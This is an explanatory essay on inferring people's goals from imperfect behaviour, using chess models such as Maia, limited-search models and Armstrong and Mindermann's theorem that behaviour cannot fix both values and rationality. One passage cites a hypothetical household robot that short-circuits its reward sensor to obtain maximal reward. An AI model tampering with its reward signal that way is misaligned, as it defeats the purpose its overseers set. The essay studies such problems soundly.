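A person can also act on a mistaken belief because they have forgotten part of the evidence for the correct one. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models someone who reasons correctly from an unreliable memory. In the paper's test, a simulated user must look at an object in a room at the bottom of a T-shaped maze, walk up to the junction and choose the arm that holds a matching object. After every step, the user forgets each remembered sighting of the object with probability θ.

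If θ is 0.4, the simulated user remembers a single sighting after three steps with probability 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. With three sightings of the same age, it has a 52 per cent chance of remembering at least one, so it makes sense to look more than once. The user with θ = 0.4 learned to look repeatedly. With θ = 0.7 it walked back to check again, and with θ = 1 it skipped the room and guessed.

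The observer has to infer both the forgetting rate and what the user currently remembers. The number of possible memories grows too fast with the length of the record to list them all, so the observer uses a *nested particle filter*, which tracks many guesses about θ and, for each guess, many sampled memories. After every step, it updates the sampled memories, works out what a user with each memory would believe, and calculates how likely that user would be to take the observed action. Guesses that predict the action well gain weight.

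Zhu and colleagues tested forgetting rates from 0 to 1 at intervals of 0.1. After 100 steps, the average estimate was within 0.009 of the true rate, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the observer took longer to rule out 0.6 because the two rates can lead to similar behaviour. The researchers also trained an assistant that used these estimates. It rarely interrupted users with good memories, gave more reminders and suggestions to moderately forgetful users, and told the most forgetful directly where to go.

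These results show that the method can recover a forgetting rate when the user forgets in the assumed way. The observer knew the user's reward function, the rules of the maze and the form of the memory process, and no humans took part. The method therefore infers an error and a belief but not yet a goal. If the goal were also unknown, a user who skips the room and guesses might forget everything or might not care which arm is right. Placing a copy of the object at the junction would distinguish these cases, because the forgetful user would then choose correctly.

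### Errors missing from the list

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models simulated drivers who overlook certain objects, such as ice on the road. Ordinary IRL couldn't reproduce one such driver's behaviour, even when the researchers allowed explanations such as an extra reward for driving on ice, random errors and a different discount rate. The fitted driver mostly visited one of two ice patches that the original had visited about equally, and sometimes failed to reach its destination. This is encouraging because it shows that inattention can affect behaviour in ways that a change of goal, at least of the kinds they tried, doesn't explain. But the observer knew the driver's real reward function and chose among biases that the researchers had specified in advance.

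*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends the approach to beliefs about how people are related. An observer would need such beliefs to understand a parent who loses to a child on purpose. However many errors and relationships researchers add to the observer's model, it can still infer only what the model includes.

Suppose the chess player wants to win but misremembers a lesson and thinks that move C, which gives away his queen, is a famous sacrifice. The observer considers only two possibilities, that he knows the true chances or that he overrates B, and gives them equal weight. With β = 2 and starting odds of 99 to 1 that he wants to win, an observer who sees him give away his queen four times will put the odds at 5 to 1 that he wants to lose. Under the observer's best explanation, that the player overrates B and wants to lose, those four moves have a probability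 of 18 per cent, so the observer could not tell from the fit that the real explanation is missing.

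## Models of limited search and the evidence from chess

To explain the Kasparov example, an observer needs an error model in which the player wants to win and reasons soundly, but stops searching before he reaches the decisive line of play. With this model, the observer can explain both why Kasparov missed a queen move that Deep Blue needed several minutes to evaluate correctly and why he doesn't miss a checkmate in one.

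### A hidden stopping point

Jacob and colleagues turn this idea into a method of inference, the latent inference budget model. It applies to any *anytime algorithm*, meaning a procedure that improves its answer step by step and can stop after any step. A chess player who looks one move ahead, then two, then three is following such a procedure. His *budget* is the number of steps he takes before stopping. The observer can't see the budget, and it may change from one decision to the next, so the observer adds up over all the possibilities:

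P(a | R) = Σ P(b) × P(a | R, b).

Here P(b) is the probability that the player stops after b steps, and P(a | R, b) is the probability that he then chooses action a if his reward function is R. The observer looks for the reward function and the distribution of budgets that together best explain the recorded actions. A single search of 100 steps also produces the results of every shorter search, so the observer doesn't need to run a separate search for each budget, which would take far too long.

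In the three-move example, a short search gives the apparent chances (0.60 for A and 0.85 for B) and a long one gives the true chances (0.90 and 0.10). A model of false belief produces the same numbers for the short search. The budget model also predicts when the mistake should disappear, which lets the observer use the clock as evidence. Suppose that a player who moves quickly has a 10 per cent chance of having searched far enough to see the problem with B, and that a long think raises this to 80 per cent. With β = 2 and starting odds of 99 to 1 that he wants to win, the observer gets these results when he plays B:

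| | Quick move | Long think |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of B if he wants to win | 51% | 23% |
| Probability of B if he wants to lose | 16% | 37% |
| Odds that he wants to win, after B | 310 to 1 | 60 to 1 |

The same capture is evidence that the player wants to win if he plays it at once, but that he wants to lose if he plays it after a long think.

### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues first tried the method on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method predicted their next step correctly 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model and 16 per cent for a model that assumed everyone looked 20 steps ahead. It also recovered the five search depths almost perfectly, and the researchers attribute its remaining errors to wrong estimates of what the exits were worth.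 The method was therefore better at inferring search depth than preferences, which makes it less useful to an observer who wants to know someone's preferences. The test was also easy, because the simulated agents chose exactly as the method assumed.

The second task used records of 948 two-person games in which a speaker described one of three colours and a listener had to pick it out. A literal speaker names the colour. A more careful speaker considers how the listener will understand the word, and may call a purplish colour "blue" if one of the others is more purple. The budget is the number of rounds of such reasoning. The method inferred that the weakest pairs could be modelled as purely literal speakers, and stronger pairs as a mixture of the two. This hardly improved the predictions. With players grouped by skill, the method identified the speaker's colour 84.0 per cent of the time,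 against 83.9 for the Boltzmann version, and with rounds grouped by difficulty it did slightly worse (82.7 against 83.5).

For chess, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time and spends more effort on the promising ones. The budget is the number of positions added to the tree. They trained a neural network on about six million moves by human players to suggest moves and estimate who would win, then used about 50,000 further moves to infer the budgets of different groups. The network alone predicted 42.1 per cent of moves. Adding a search with a fixed budget raised this to 43.6 per cent, and inferring the budget raised it to about 44.2 per cent.

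These gains are small, but the inferred budgets make sense. They were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents, and in games with more time. The method fitted each group's budget separately, so it did not force this result. The trend with skill also agrees with *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden and colleagues, 2023), which Jacob and colleagues place among the approaches that make stronger assumptions about how people plan.

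In the chess task, Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player was trying to win and inferred only how far each group searched. Of the three tasks, only the maze required the observer to infer both an agent's budget and what it valued, and it had no human participants.

### Putting a price on thinking

A player who misses something by stopping early may still have stopped at the right time. Resource rationality, which counts the cost of thinking, shows how this could be true of move B. Suppose the player has looked a few moves ahead and likes the free knight. He knows from experience that one in twenty captures that look this good allows a forced loss. If he searched further and found such a loss, he would switch from a move with a 0.10 chance of winning to A, which looks to him like 0.60. On average, the extra search is therefore worth

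0.05 × (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.025 of a win.

If the search takes four minutes, and having those minutes later is worth more than 0.025 of a win, he should take the knight immediately, even though doing so will lose him this game.

Ho and Griffiths find this approach attractive because it could predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A theory that assumes perfect rationality applies everywhere but is often wrong. A list of known biases is more accurate in the situations where psychologists found them, but it is hard to tell which bias will dominate in a new situation. If the biases follow from limits on thinking, an observer can use those limits to predict behaviour elsewhere.

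In the closely related idea of *rational inattention*, an agent could find out exactly how good each option is, but doing so takes effort, so it relies partly on habit. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) gives a general version in which the agent maximises its expected reward minus penalties for decision, specification and recognition complexity, each with its own weight. An observer can then try to infer the weights from behaviour, and so describe how flexible someone's decisions are or how optimistic their beliefs are.

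With a single choice and a single price λ on departing from habit, the best policy is

P(a) ∝ habit(a) × exp(value of a / λ),

where habit(a) is how often the agent would choose a without thinking. This is the Boltzmann rule with a habit added and 1/λ in place of β. Suppose a player's habit is to take free pieces, so that without thinking he would play B 80 per cent of the time, A 15 per cent and C 5 per cent. If he wants to win and thinking is cheap (λ = 0.05), he almost always plays A. At λ = 0.5 he plays B about half the time, and at λ = 1 about two thirds of the time. At λ = 0.5, B is only 1.8 times likelier from a player with the same habit who wants to lose, compared with 3.0 times under the ordinary Boltzmann rule. Allowing for habit therefore weakens the false evidence that he wants to lose but does not remove it.

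The main objection to such models is that they can fit any behaviour with some choice of penalty for thinking. If an observer assigns no penalty to the procedure that produced the player's moves and a prohibitive penalty to every other procedure, the moves count as optimal whether the player wanted to win or lose. An observer who is free to choose the penalties after seeing the moves therefore hasn't explained them.

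The usual reply is to fix the search costs in advance, or at least to require the same costs to explain behaviour in many situations. If searching one move deeper takes a player ten seconds, then halving his time should produce more mistakes in positions that need a deep search and hardly any more in positions with an obvious recapture. If the extra mistakes appeared in the recapture positions instead, the theory would be wrong. Similarly, in the test of utility maximisation that Krishnamurthy adapts from economics, purchases can contradict the theory because the observer knows the prices. Without the prices, the same purchases would rule out very little. Krishnamurthy then asks how an analyst could tell whether an agent is choosing well when it also chooses what to observe.

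This is a good reply to the charge that the theory is empty, but it is less help to an observer trying to infer a player's goals. Choices can't separate either λ or β from the scale of the reward, so a player who finds thinking hard may make the same mistakes as one who doesn't much care about the result. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which parts of the model the researcher imposes and which the data determine.

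### Weak engines and weak players

The easiest way to build a player with limited search is to stop a strong engine's search early. Chess websites offer such engines to give amateurs a chance of winning. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested whether these engines make the same mistakes as amateurs. They took games from the free chess site Lichess and sorted them into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions in each. They left out the opening moves, which people often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left. Then they counted how often each program chose the same move as the human.

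Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, matched between 33 and 41 per cent of human moves at search depths from 1 to 15. Stopping it early made it play worse but not more like a weak human. Every version matched strong players more often than weak ones, and the strongest versions were the best predictors at almost every skill level. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched up to 46 per cent, but no version of it was much better at predicting one skill level than another.

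The researchers then built Maia, which uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns from human games to predict the move a person will play. They trained a separate version for each rating group on 12 million games. The highest accuracy was 52.9 per cent, and each version was most accurate for players rated close to those in its training games.

Maia also predicted bad moves, including serious blunders, better than Leela did. A separate network learned to predict whether a player was about to blunder. Given the position, the players' ratings and their remaining time, it was right 71.7 per cent of the time on a test where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Given only the position, it was right 67.7 per cent of the time. So a good part of human error depends on the position in ways that many players share, as the earlier study of endgames also found.

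This evidence counts against the simplest model of limited search, in which a player examines every line to a fixed depth and then stops. People instead look at a few moves that seem natural, sometimes a long way ahead, and can overlook a quiet reply on the second move. The search used by Jacob and colleagues starts from moves that humans tend to play, which may explain why it improved their predictions when a shortened Stockfish search predicts poorly.

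The evidence on this point is mixed. Adding a short tree search to Maia lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes a later program, Allie, whose accuracy barely changes when it searches. A network trained on millions of human moves has probably learned the usual results of human calculation, so explicit search adds little. If so, a program can predict the effects of limited search without representing the search, and an observer can't infer the player's search budget from the program.

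### From Maia to Maia-3

The original Maia versions were trained independently, so their predictions could change erratically from one rating level to the next. One version might predict that players would handle a position well, while the version for slightly stronger players predicted a terrible mistake. This is a weakness in a model of human error, since people generally improve more smoothly. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the separate versions with one network that takes both players' ratings as input. The probability Maia-2 gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27 per cent of a random sample of positions, compared with 1 per cent for the original. On its own test set, Maia-2 correctly predicted 53.3 per cent of moves, against 51.4 per cent for the best single version of Maia.

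Results from different test sets are hard to compare, because fast games and time trouble make moves less predictable. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, list several programs' results on the same 884,049 positions from 2022, alongside their own Maia-3:

| Program | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the version nearest the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
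| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Much of the progress came from information that earlier programs lacked. Maia-3 takes the previous seven positions as input along with the current one, and its accuracy drops substantially without them. *Otter* (2026) reports a similar effect: its program predicted 47.6 per cent of moves from the position alone and 55.2 per cent in its full version, which also uses time and the history of the game. The full version scored about two points above the published figure for Maia-2, though Maia-2 was not rerun on the same positions. Earlier moves matter because they reveal a player's plans and weaknesses, which the board alone doesn't show.

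These programs describe a typical player of a given strength, whereas the observer in the thought experiment wants to understand one man. *Matilda* (2026) summarises earlier work in which further training on a single player's games raised Maia's accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points. This took at least 5,000 games, and with about 1,000 the ordinary Maia was often better. A newer method needs only about 20 games because it starts from players who resemble the new one. However, in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), training Maia-2 on individual players improved its average accuracy by only 0.5 per cent, and the paper concludes that accuracy is a limited measure of how well a program captures someone's style.

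### What the clock does to errors

If players err because they stop searching too soon, they should err more when they have less time. Maia and its successors couldn't show this, because their training data left out moves made in time trouble. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, kept those moves and gave their program the players' remaining time and recent pace. On about 1.5 million positions from May 2026, it predicted 56.8 per cent of moves, against 55.5 for Maia-3. Most of the advantage disappeared on the kind of positions Maia-3 was trained on (57.9 against 57.5).

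Human play worsened sharply as time ran out. Players with more than half their time left lost an average of 60 centipawns per move compared with the engine's choice (100 centipawns are worth one pawn). With less than 5 per cent of their time left, they lost an average of 136. Their thinking time per move fell from 4.5 seconds to 1.2.

Positions reached in time trouble could be harder, so the researchers also changed the clock while keeping the position the same. Human players blundered in 11.6 per cent of the positions they reached with under 5 per cent of their time left. The program blundered in 11.4 per cent of these positions when given the real clock, but in only 9.0 per cent when given a clock showing plenty of time. A version trained without clock data blundered in 9.5 per cent.

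Dziwniel and Lu caution that these results describe programs fitted to human games, not human behaviour. No person played the same position twice with different amounts of time on the clock. Still, a program trained on human games is unlikely to show this effect unless time pressure changes people's moves. The results are good evidence that some errors come from stopping the search too soon, although hurried players also rely more on recognising familiar patterns, which a model of shortened search may not capture.

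The program also predicts how long a player will think before each possible move. Its average error was 2.33 seconds when it was given the player's move, and 3.75 seconds when the researchers removed the part that depends on the move. A quick recapture and a dangerous sacrifice in the same position take different amounts of thought. An observer would need this kind of information to fill in a table like the one above for quick and slow captures.

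Allie also predicts human thinking time and uses the prediction to decide how far to search. Zhang and colleagues had versions of the program play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. When its search grew in proportion to the predicted thinking time, Allie's strength was within 49 rating points of its opponents' on average, much closer than with no search or a fixed-length search. This doesn't show that Allie made the same mistakes as its opponents, since Stockfish with a shortened search can also match a person's strength.

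### Predicting a blunder without knowing the goal

None of these programs represents what the player wants. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) similarly notes that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind human decisions. If Maia has learned that people rated 1500 often take a certain knight, its prediction would be the same whether they take it because they want to win and overlook the reply, or because they like capturing knights.

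McIlroy-Young and colleagues nevertheless identify mistakes, counting a move as a blunder if, according to Stockfish, it lowers the player's probability of winning by at least 10 percentage points. This definition assumes that the player wants to win. Move B lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.10, so it counts as a blunder whether the player overlooked the reply or intended to lose. The assumption is obviously reasonable for almost all games, but the researchers supplied it themselves, and the program's accuracy doesn't confirm it. The next section sets out the general argument that accurate prediction cannot show which error model is correct.

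A move predictor can still partly replace an error model. Bayes' rule requires the probability that someone who wants to win would play a given move. If nearly everyone in the training games wants to win, the predictor's output is a good estimate of that probability. In the three-move example with β = 2, if one player in a hundred were trying to lose, the predicted probability of B would rise only from 14.6 to 14.9 per cent.

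Unlike the Boltzmann rule, this estimate includes the errors people actually make, which is an important advantage. Suppose the predictor estimates that beginners play B 55 per cent of the time and grandmasters 1 per cent, and that anyone who wants to lose plays it 43 per cent of the time. An observer who starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the player wants to win will, after seeing B, end at about 126 to 1 for a beginner and 2.3 to 1 for a grandmaster. The estimate correctly treats the beginner's blunder as slight evidence that he wants to win.

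The weak point is the 43 per cent figure, which comes from applying the Boltzmann rule to a player who wants to lose. The predictor can't model such players because its training games record moves and ratings but not motives. To compare two goals, the observer therefore has to combine a well-tested model of people who want to win with a guess about people who don't.

Resignations raise the same problem. In Allie, resigning is one more move a player can choose, while Dziwniel and Lu's program has a separate part that predicts it. About 29 per cent of the resignations that part predicts are correct, which is impressive given that players resign in only 0.5 per cent of the test positions. A similar program trained on enough games by elite players might have predicted that Kasparov would resign game 2. That would show that his decision was normal for a player in his situation, but not that the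 position was drawn or that he would have preferred the draw.

### How to tell that someone is losing on purpose

Some players lose deliberately, for money or to get easier opponents. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did not test whether Maia could detect them. A blunder to which the predictor assigns a very low probability for a player of that strength is not reliable evidence of deliberate losing, because it could also come from illness, a distraction or a slip of the mouse. Looking for such blunders could also miss deliberate ones, since a player who wants to lose without attracting attention will choose B, which looks like an honest mistake, over C, which gives away the queen.

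Models of limited search suggest a better test, which is to see what the player does with more time. The table shows how often he finds the best move, A, in the three-move example with β = 2:

| | Short search | Long search |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to win | 34% | 72% |
| Wants to lose | 22% | 9% |

More thinking makes a player who is trying to win better at winning, and one who is trying to lose better at losing. An observer could therefore learn more about a player's goal by comparing his fast and slow games than by studying either set alone. This test also assumes that he uses the extra time to pursue his goal. Russell's backwards player, who wants to lose but reliably chooses winning moves, violates that assumption and would appear to be trying to win.

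The test also requires many games, because honest players blunder too. Dziwniel and Lu found that their program blundered in 5.2 per cent of positions when it assumed it had a full clock. If honest players blunder at that rate, they will make three or more blunders in 20 such positions in about one game in 12. Suppose that one game in a thousand is thrown and that every thrown game contains at least three blunders. An observer who accused every player with three or more blunders would accuse about 83 honest players for each guilty one.

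A pattern across games is more informative. If a player makes three or more blunders in each of five games on which someone has placed large bets, this would happen by chance only about once in 250,000 times. Even if the observer initially saw only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the player was throwing these games, the odds would now be about 250 to 1 that he was. But this calculation treats the five games as independent, the same mistake that made five captures of the knight look like a wish to lose. Large bets might make an honest player nervous in all five games. To separate nerves from bribery, the observer could check whether the player also plays badly in important games that nobody has bet on.

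A careful cheat can defeat most of these checks. He can play honestly until he reaches a position where players of his strength often go wrong, then make the usual mistake on purpose. One such move is enough to lose a game, and even a perfect move predictor would not flag it as unusual.

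## Why behaviour alone cannot fix both goals and rationality

Suppose a move predictor were never wrong. An observer would then have a complete table of what Kasparov does in every position, against every opponent and with any amount of time left on the clock. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagines such a table for a whole human life, listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences. Given this table and unlimited computing power, the observer has to find any reasonable account of what the person wants, even an approximate one. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes the practical limits on data and computing. He thinks it is still wide open.

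Better prediction can't solve this problem. Researchers usually choose between models by their accuracy, but the table is already perfectly accurate, and an assistant that follows it will resign game 2 just as Kasparov did. To do better, the assistant has to depart from the table somewhere, and it can only know where by using an error model. That departure would lower its score on any test of accuracy. This is why Christiano treats the error model as the main part of the problem.

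He accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks where people choose almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they will work for designing a city or running a company. Asking what the human brain is "really" optimising doesn't help, because the most likely principled answer is reproductive success, and few people want an assistant to maximise that for them.

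### Every goal fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann turned this worry into a theorem. In their set-up, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a policy names exactly one action for each situation. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if the planner turns that reward function into that policy:

p(R) = π.

The observer knows the person's whole policy and how the environment works, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. The policy assigns one fixed action to each situation. It can still describe human behaviour, because a situation can include everything that has happened to the person so far, and a fixed rule can imitate randomness.

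Their first theorem has two parts:

1. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
2. For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

The first part holds because one possible planner returns π whatever reward function it receives, so it returns π for R too. The second part only restates what it means for p to be able to produce π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it shows that even a person's complete behaviour rules out no reward function, and rules out only the planners that could never have produced that behaviour.

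The result doesn't depend on one peculiar planner. In the three-move example, move A wins much later, B takes a knight but loses, and C gives away the queen. The player wants either to win or to lose, and a planner assigns one move to each goal, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible planners. Three planners assign B to the goal of winning, and three assign B to the goal of losing. An observer who sees the player choose B therefore has three compatible planners for each goal.

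Observing more positions doesn't reveal whether the player wants to win or lose. Ten positions with three moves each allow 59,049 policies. For each policy, exactly 59,049 planners would produce it from a wish to win, and the same number would produce it from a wish to lose. An observer that gave every planner equal weight would therefore never change its starting odds of 99 to 1.

Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of the philosopher David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. Here the reward function corresponds to what ought to be, and behaviour to what is.

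### Five explanations of one capture

Some compatible pairs are very easy to construct. Armstrong and Mindermann build three *degenerate* ones, meaning pairs that fit the behaviour without explaining anything about it. They also show how to turn any pair into its opposite. For this they define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that treats every reward function as if it were the reverse:

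−p(R) = p(−R).

The player may take the knight because he wants to win but doesn't look far enough ahead. The table compares this explanation with the four others. For each explanation, the last column gives the move a strong assistant would choose for him if it accepted that explanation and maximised the reward.

| Explanation | Reward for A, B, C | How he chooses | Assistant plays |
|---|---|---|---|
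| Wants to win, searches briefly | 0.90, 0.10, 0.05 | Picks the move that looks best | A |
| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0 | Takes the knight whatever he wants | Anything |
| Greedy | 0, 1, 0 | Picks the move with the highest reward | B |
| Negated greedy | 0, −1, 0 | Picks the move with the lowest reward | A or C |
| Hates winning, searches briefly | −0.90, −0.10, −0.05 | Picks the move that looks worst | C |

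In the greedy pair, the reward function gives 1 for doing exactly what he does and 0 for anything else. He therefore does what he wants by definition, and an assistant that believed this would copy him.

The last row describes a Kasparov who hates winning and always picks the move he wants least. He searches only a few moves ahead and estimates his chance of winning as 60 per cent with A, 85 per cent with B and 5 per cent with C, so he chooses B and takes the knight. This is Russell's straw man with a short search added. By the definition of −p, the negated planner applied to the negated reward gives p(−(−R)) = p(R), so he and a Kasparov who wants to win, using the same short search, play the same move in every position. An assistant that accepted this explanation would try to help him lose, for example by giving away his queen.

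None of the three degenerate pairs allows for someone who usually does well but sometimes makes mistakes, which is how nearly everyone would describe a chess player. In the indifferent and greedy pairs, the person never makes a mistake, because no other policy would get more reward. In the negated greedy pair, he makes the largest possible mistake at every step.

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an example in which the observer knows the agent's entire program. A machine has a left and a right button. It presses the left one every turn until someone outside presses a third button, then switches to the right one. If the third button is pressed again, the machine switches back to the left. After a large number of turns, it shuts off.

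Armstrong offers three readings of this machine, and its program is the same under all of them. Its goal may be to press the left button, in which case the third button works like coercive brain surgery. Its goal may instead be to press the right button, in which case the outsider frees it from something like an annoying social obligation. Or it may be fully rational throughout, and the third button changes which press it enjoys.

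A machine this simple arguably has no preferences to find, but the same three readings apply to people under outside influence. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and, when they buy the product, naively infers that they really like it. The purchases fit both new tastes that the buyers pursue rationally and old tastes that the advertisements have overridden.

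One reader of Armstrong's post replied that biology would settle the matter for a human. If pressing the third button lowered the person's evolutionary fitness, it did damage, and the first reading would be right. This answer assumes that people want whatever is good for their fitness. Armstrong and Mindermann reject this assumption when they discuss attempts to explain biases as good use of limited computing power in the environments where humans evolved.

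### At least half of the worst possible loss

An assistant that can't tell which goal is right might still look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved a limit on how well such an assistant can do. The paper studies machines whose reward signal may be faulty. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. The robot could treat that reading as false and bake cakes instead, but if any reading may be false, the false one could be the reading it gets for baking cakes.

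Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to preference inference by treating an irrational person's behaviour as a faulty signal of what they want. The proof pairs every reward function with its mirror image. In the three-move example, the mirror images are wanting to win and wanting to lose, since the chances of winning and losing always add up to 1. For each goal, the table shows the assistant's regret, which is how far its move falls short of the best one.

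| Assistant plays | Regret if he wants to win | Regret if he wants to lose |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.85 | 0 |
| A or C, by tossing a coin | 0.425 | 0.425 |

Each row adds up to 0.85, because whatever the assistant gains for one goal it loses for the other. The larger of the two numbers must therefore be at least half of 0.85, and tossing a coin achieves exactly that. In general, if V(π) is the total reward that policy π earns under R, it earns −V(π) under −R, and

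regret under R + regret under −R = (largest V) − (smallest V).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on what the assistant does, so we can choose the reward function that makes it largest. This shows that for any policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the greatest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem for regret measured as a share of what was attainable. When a reward function and its inverse are both possible, no policy can guarantee losing less than half of what was attainable. In the paper's example, the best policy also alternates between two options.

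This bound applies only to the worst case. An assistant that was 99 per cent sure that the player wants to win could play A, with an expected regret of 0.01 × 0.85 = 0.0085. That confidence would have to come from something other than his behaviour. Everitt and colleagues say that their theorem is not surprising, because allowing every possible fault removes any connection between the signal and the truth. They take the theorem as a reason to state precisely how the signal is related to the truth.

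### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar difficulty when they fit a curve, because infinitely many curves pass through any set of points. They choose among them using Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve more belief. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule doesn't reliably eliminate a man who takes the knight regardless of what he wants, even though he looks like an artificial construction.

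They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. Start with the shortest program that produces any compatible pair. Now extend it in three steps:

1. Apply the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy π.
2. Build the planner that always returns π.
3. Attach a reward function that is zero everywhere.

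The result is the indifferent pair. The extra steps need only a few lines of code, however complicated the person is. A similar extension gives the greedy pair. It needs a reward function that runs π and checks whether the action matches, and a planner that loops through the actions and keeps the best. So for each degenerate pair,

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c,

where c is the length of the longest extension. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and c is 100, no degenerate pair takes more than 1,000,100 bits. Negation is equally cheap, and negating twice restores the original pair. The true pair and its opposite therefore differ in complexity by at most c, in one direction or the other.

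All of this depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the character 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such tricks by calling a language *c-reasonable* if building the degenerate pairs and negating a pair adds at most c to the length. They rely on intuition for how small c must be, and they note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

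Even in a reasonable language, this doesn't show that Occam's razor favours the wrong pair. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If the sensible pair were the simplest and each degenerate pair were 100 bits longer, each degenerate pair would be about 10^30 times less likely than the sensible one.

### The step that is a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore also requires the sensible pair to be considerably more complex than the simplest one. They argue for this conjecture informally, because a formal proof would need a precise definition of "sensible", which would already solve the problem.

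Part of the argument is that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about human error. In one cited experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. The pair must imply how strong this effect is for particular goods and particular people, not only that it exists. Judging whether someone is being irrational, like recognising a face, feels easy but is hard to write down as a program.

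They also argue that much of this detail isn't in the policy. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so anyone who splits a policy into wants and errors has to choose a way of judging that the policy doesn't determine. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for making this split and haven't found one.

None of these arguments is conclusive. A sensible pair can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the policy, because the policy is complex too. If Kasparov's brain contains something like a wish to win and a search for moves, the shortest program for his behaviour may contain them as well. The indifferent pair would then have to include that program and would be slightly longer. Centuries of failed searching are also weak evidence, since nobody has searched by comparing the lengths of all possible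 programs.

A defender of the conjecture can answer that the sensible pair has to produce both the policy and a list of which actions are mistakes. If no short program derives that list from the policy, producing both takes more code than producing the policy alone. This is correct, but the two sides disagree about whether such a short program exists.

One reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, thought the regret bound added little to the theorem of Everitt and colleagues and considered the simplicity result the main contribution. In the same published review, the reviewer called a formal assumption about complexity in the draft strong and unjustified. The authors' explanation in their response convinced the reviewer, who raised the score. The final version presents the claim as a conjecture.

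Another objection is that the argument would work equally well against physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and that split also has degenerate versions, such as a law stating that exactly this history happens, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics. Physicists, however, can set up many different initial conditions and watch the same laws act on each. An observer cannot change what Kasparov wants, keep his planner the same, and watch him play. Asking him to lose on purpose comes close, but the observer must then assume that he adopts the new goal.

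The result on negated pairs doesn't depend on the conjecture. Engineers often write planning programs that minimise a penalty instead of maximising a reward. The same program, which picks the move with the lowest number, could describe a player who avoids what he dislikes or one who picks what he wants least, depending on whether the number is labelled a penalty or a reward. So even if the critics are right and Occam's razor eliminates the degenerate pairs, it gives no good reason to prefer the Kasparov who loves winning to the one who hates it.

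### The ambiguity that more environments can reduce

IRL had an ambiguity problem before researchers considered irrational agents. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change what an assistant would do.

A more troublesome kind remains even when the observer knows the error model exactly. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, expert behaviour then fixes the reward function only up to a *potential*, a number Φ(s) attached to each situation s. Two people behave identically if their reward functions r and r′ are related by

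r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average Φ of the next situation) − Φ(s),

where γ sets how much the future counts. For example, suppose one player cares only about the result. Another also gets a reward of 0.3 for going a knight ahead and gives back 0.3 when that advantage or the game ends. With γ = 1, the extra rewards always cancel, so the two play the same moves.

A change in the rules can distinguish the two players. Suppose a captured knight returned to the board at once. The second player would still enjoy the capture but would never have an advantage to give back, so he would go out of his way to take knights, while the first would not. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that observing an optimal agent in enough different environments can remove this kind of ambiguity.

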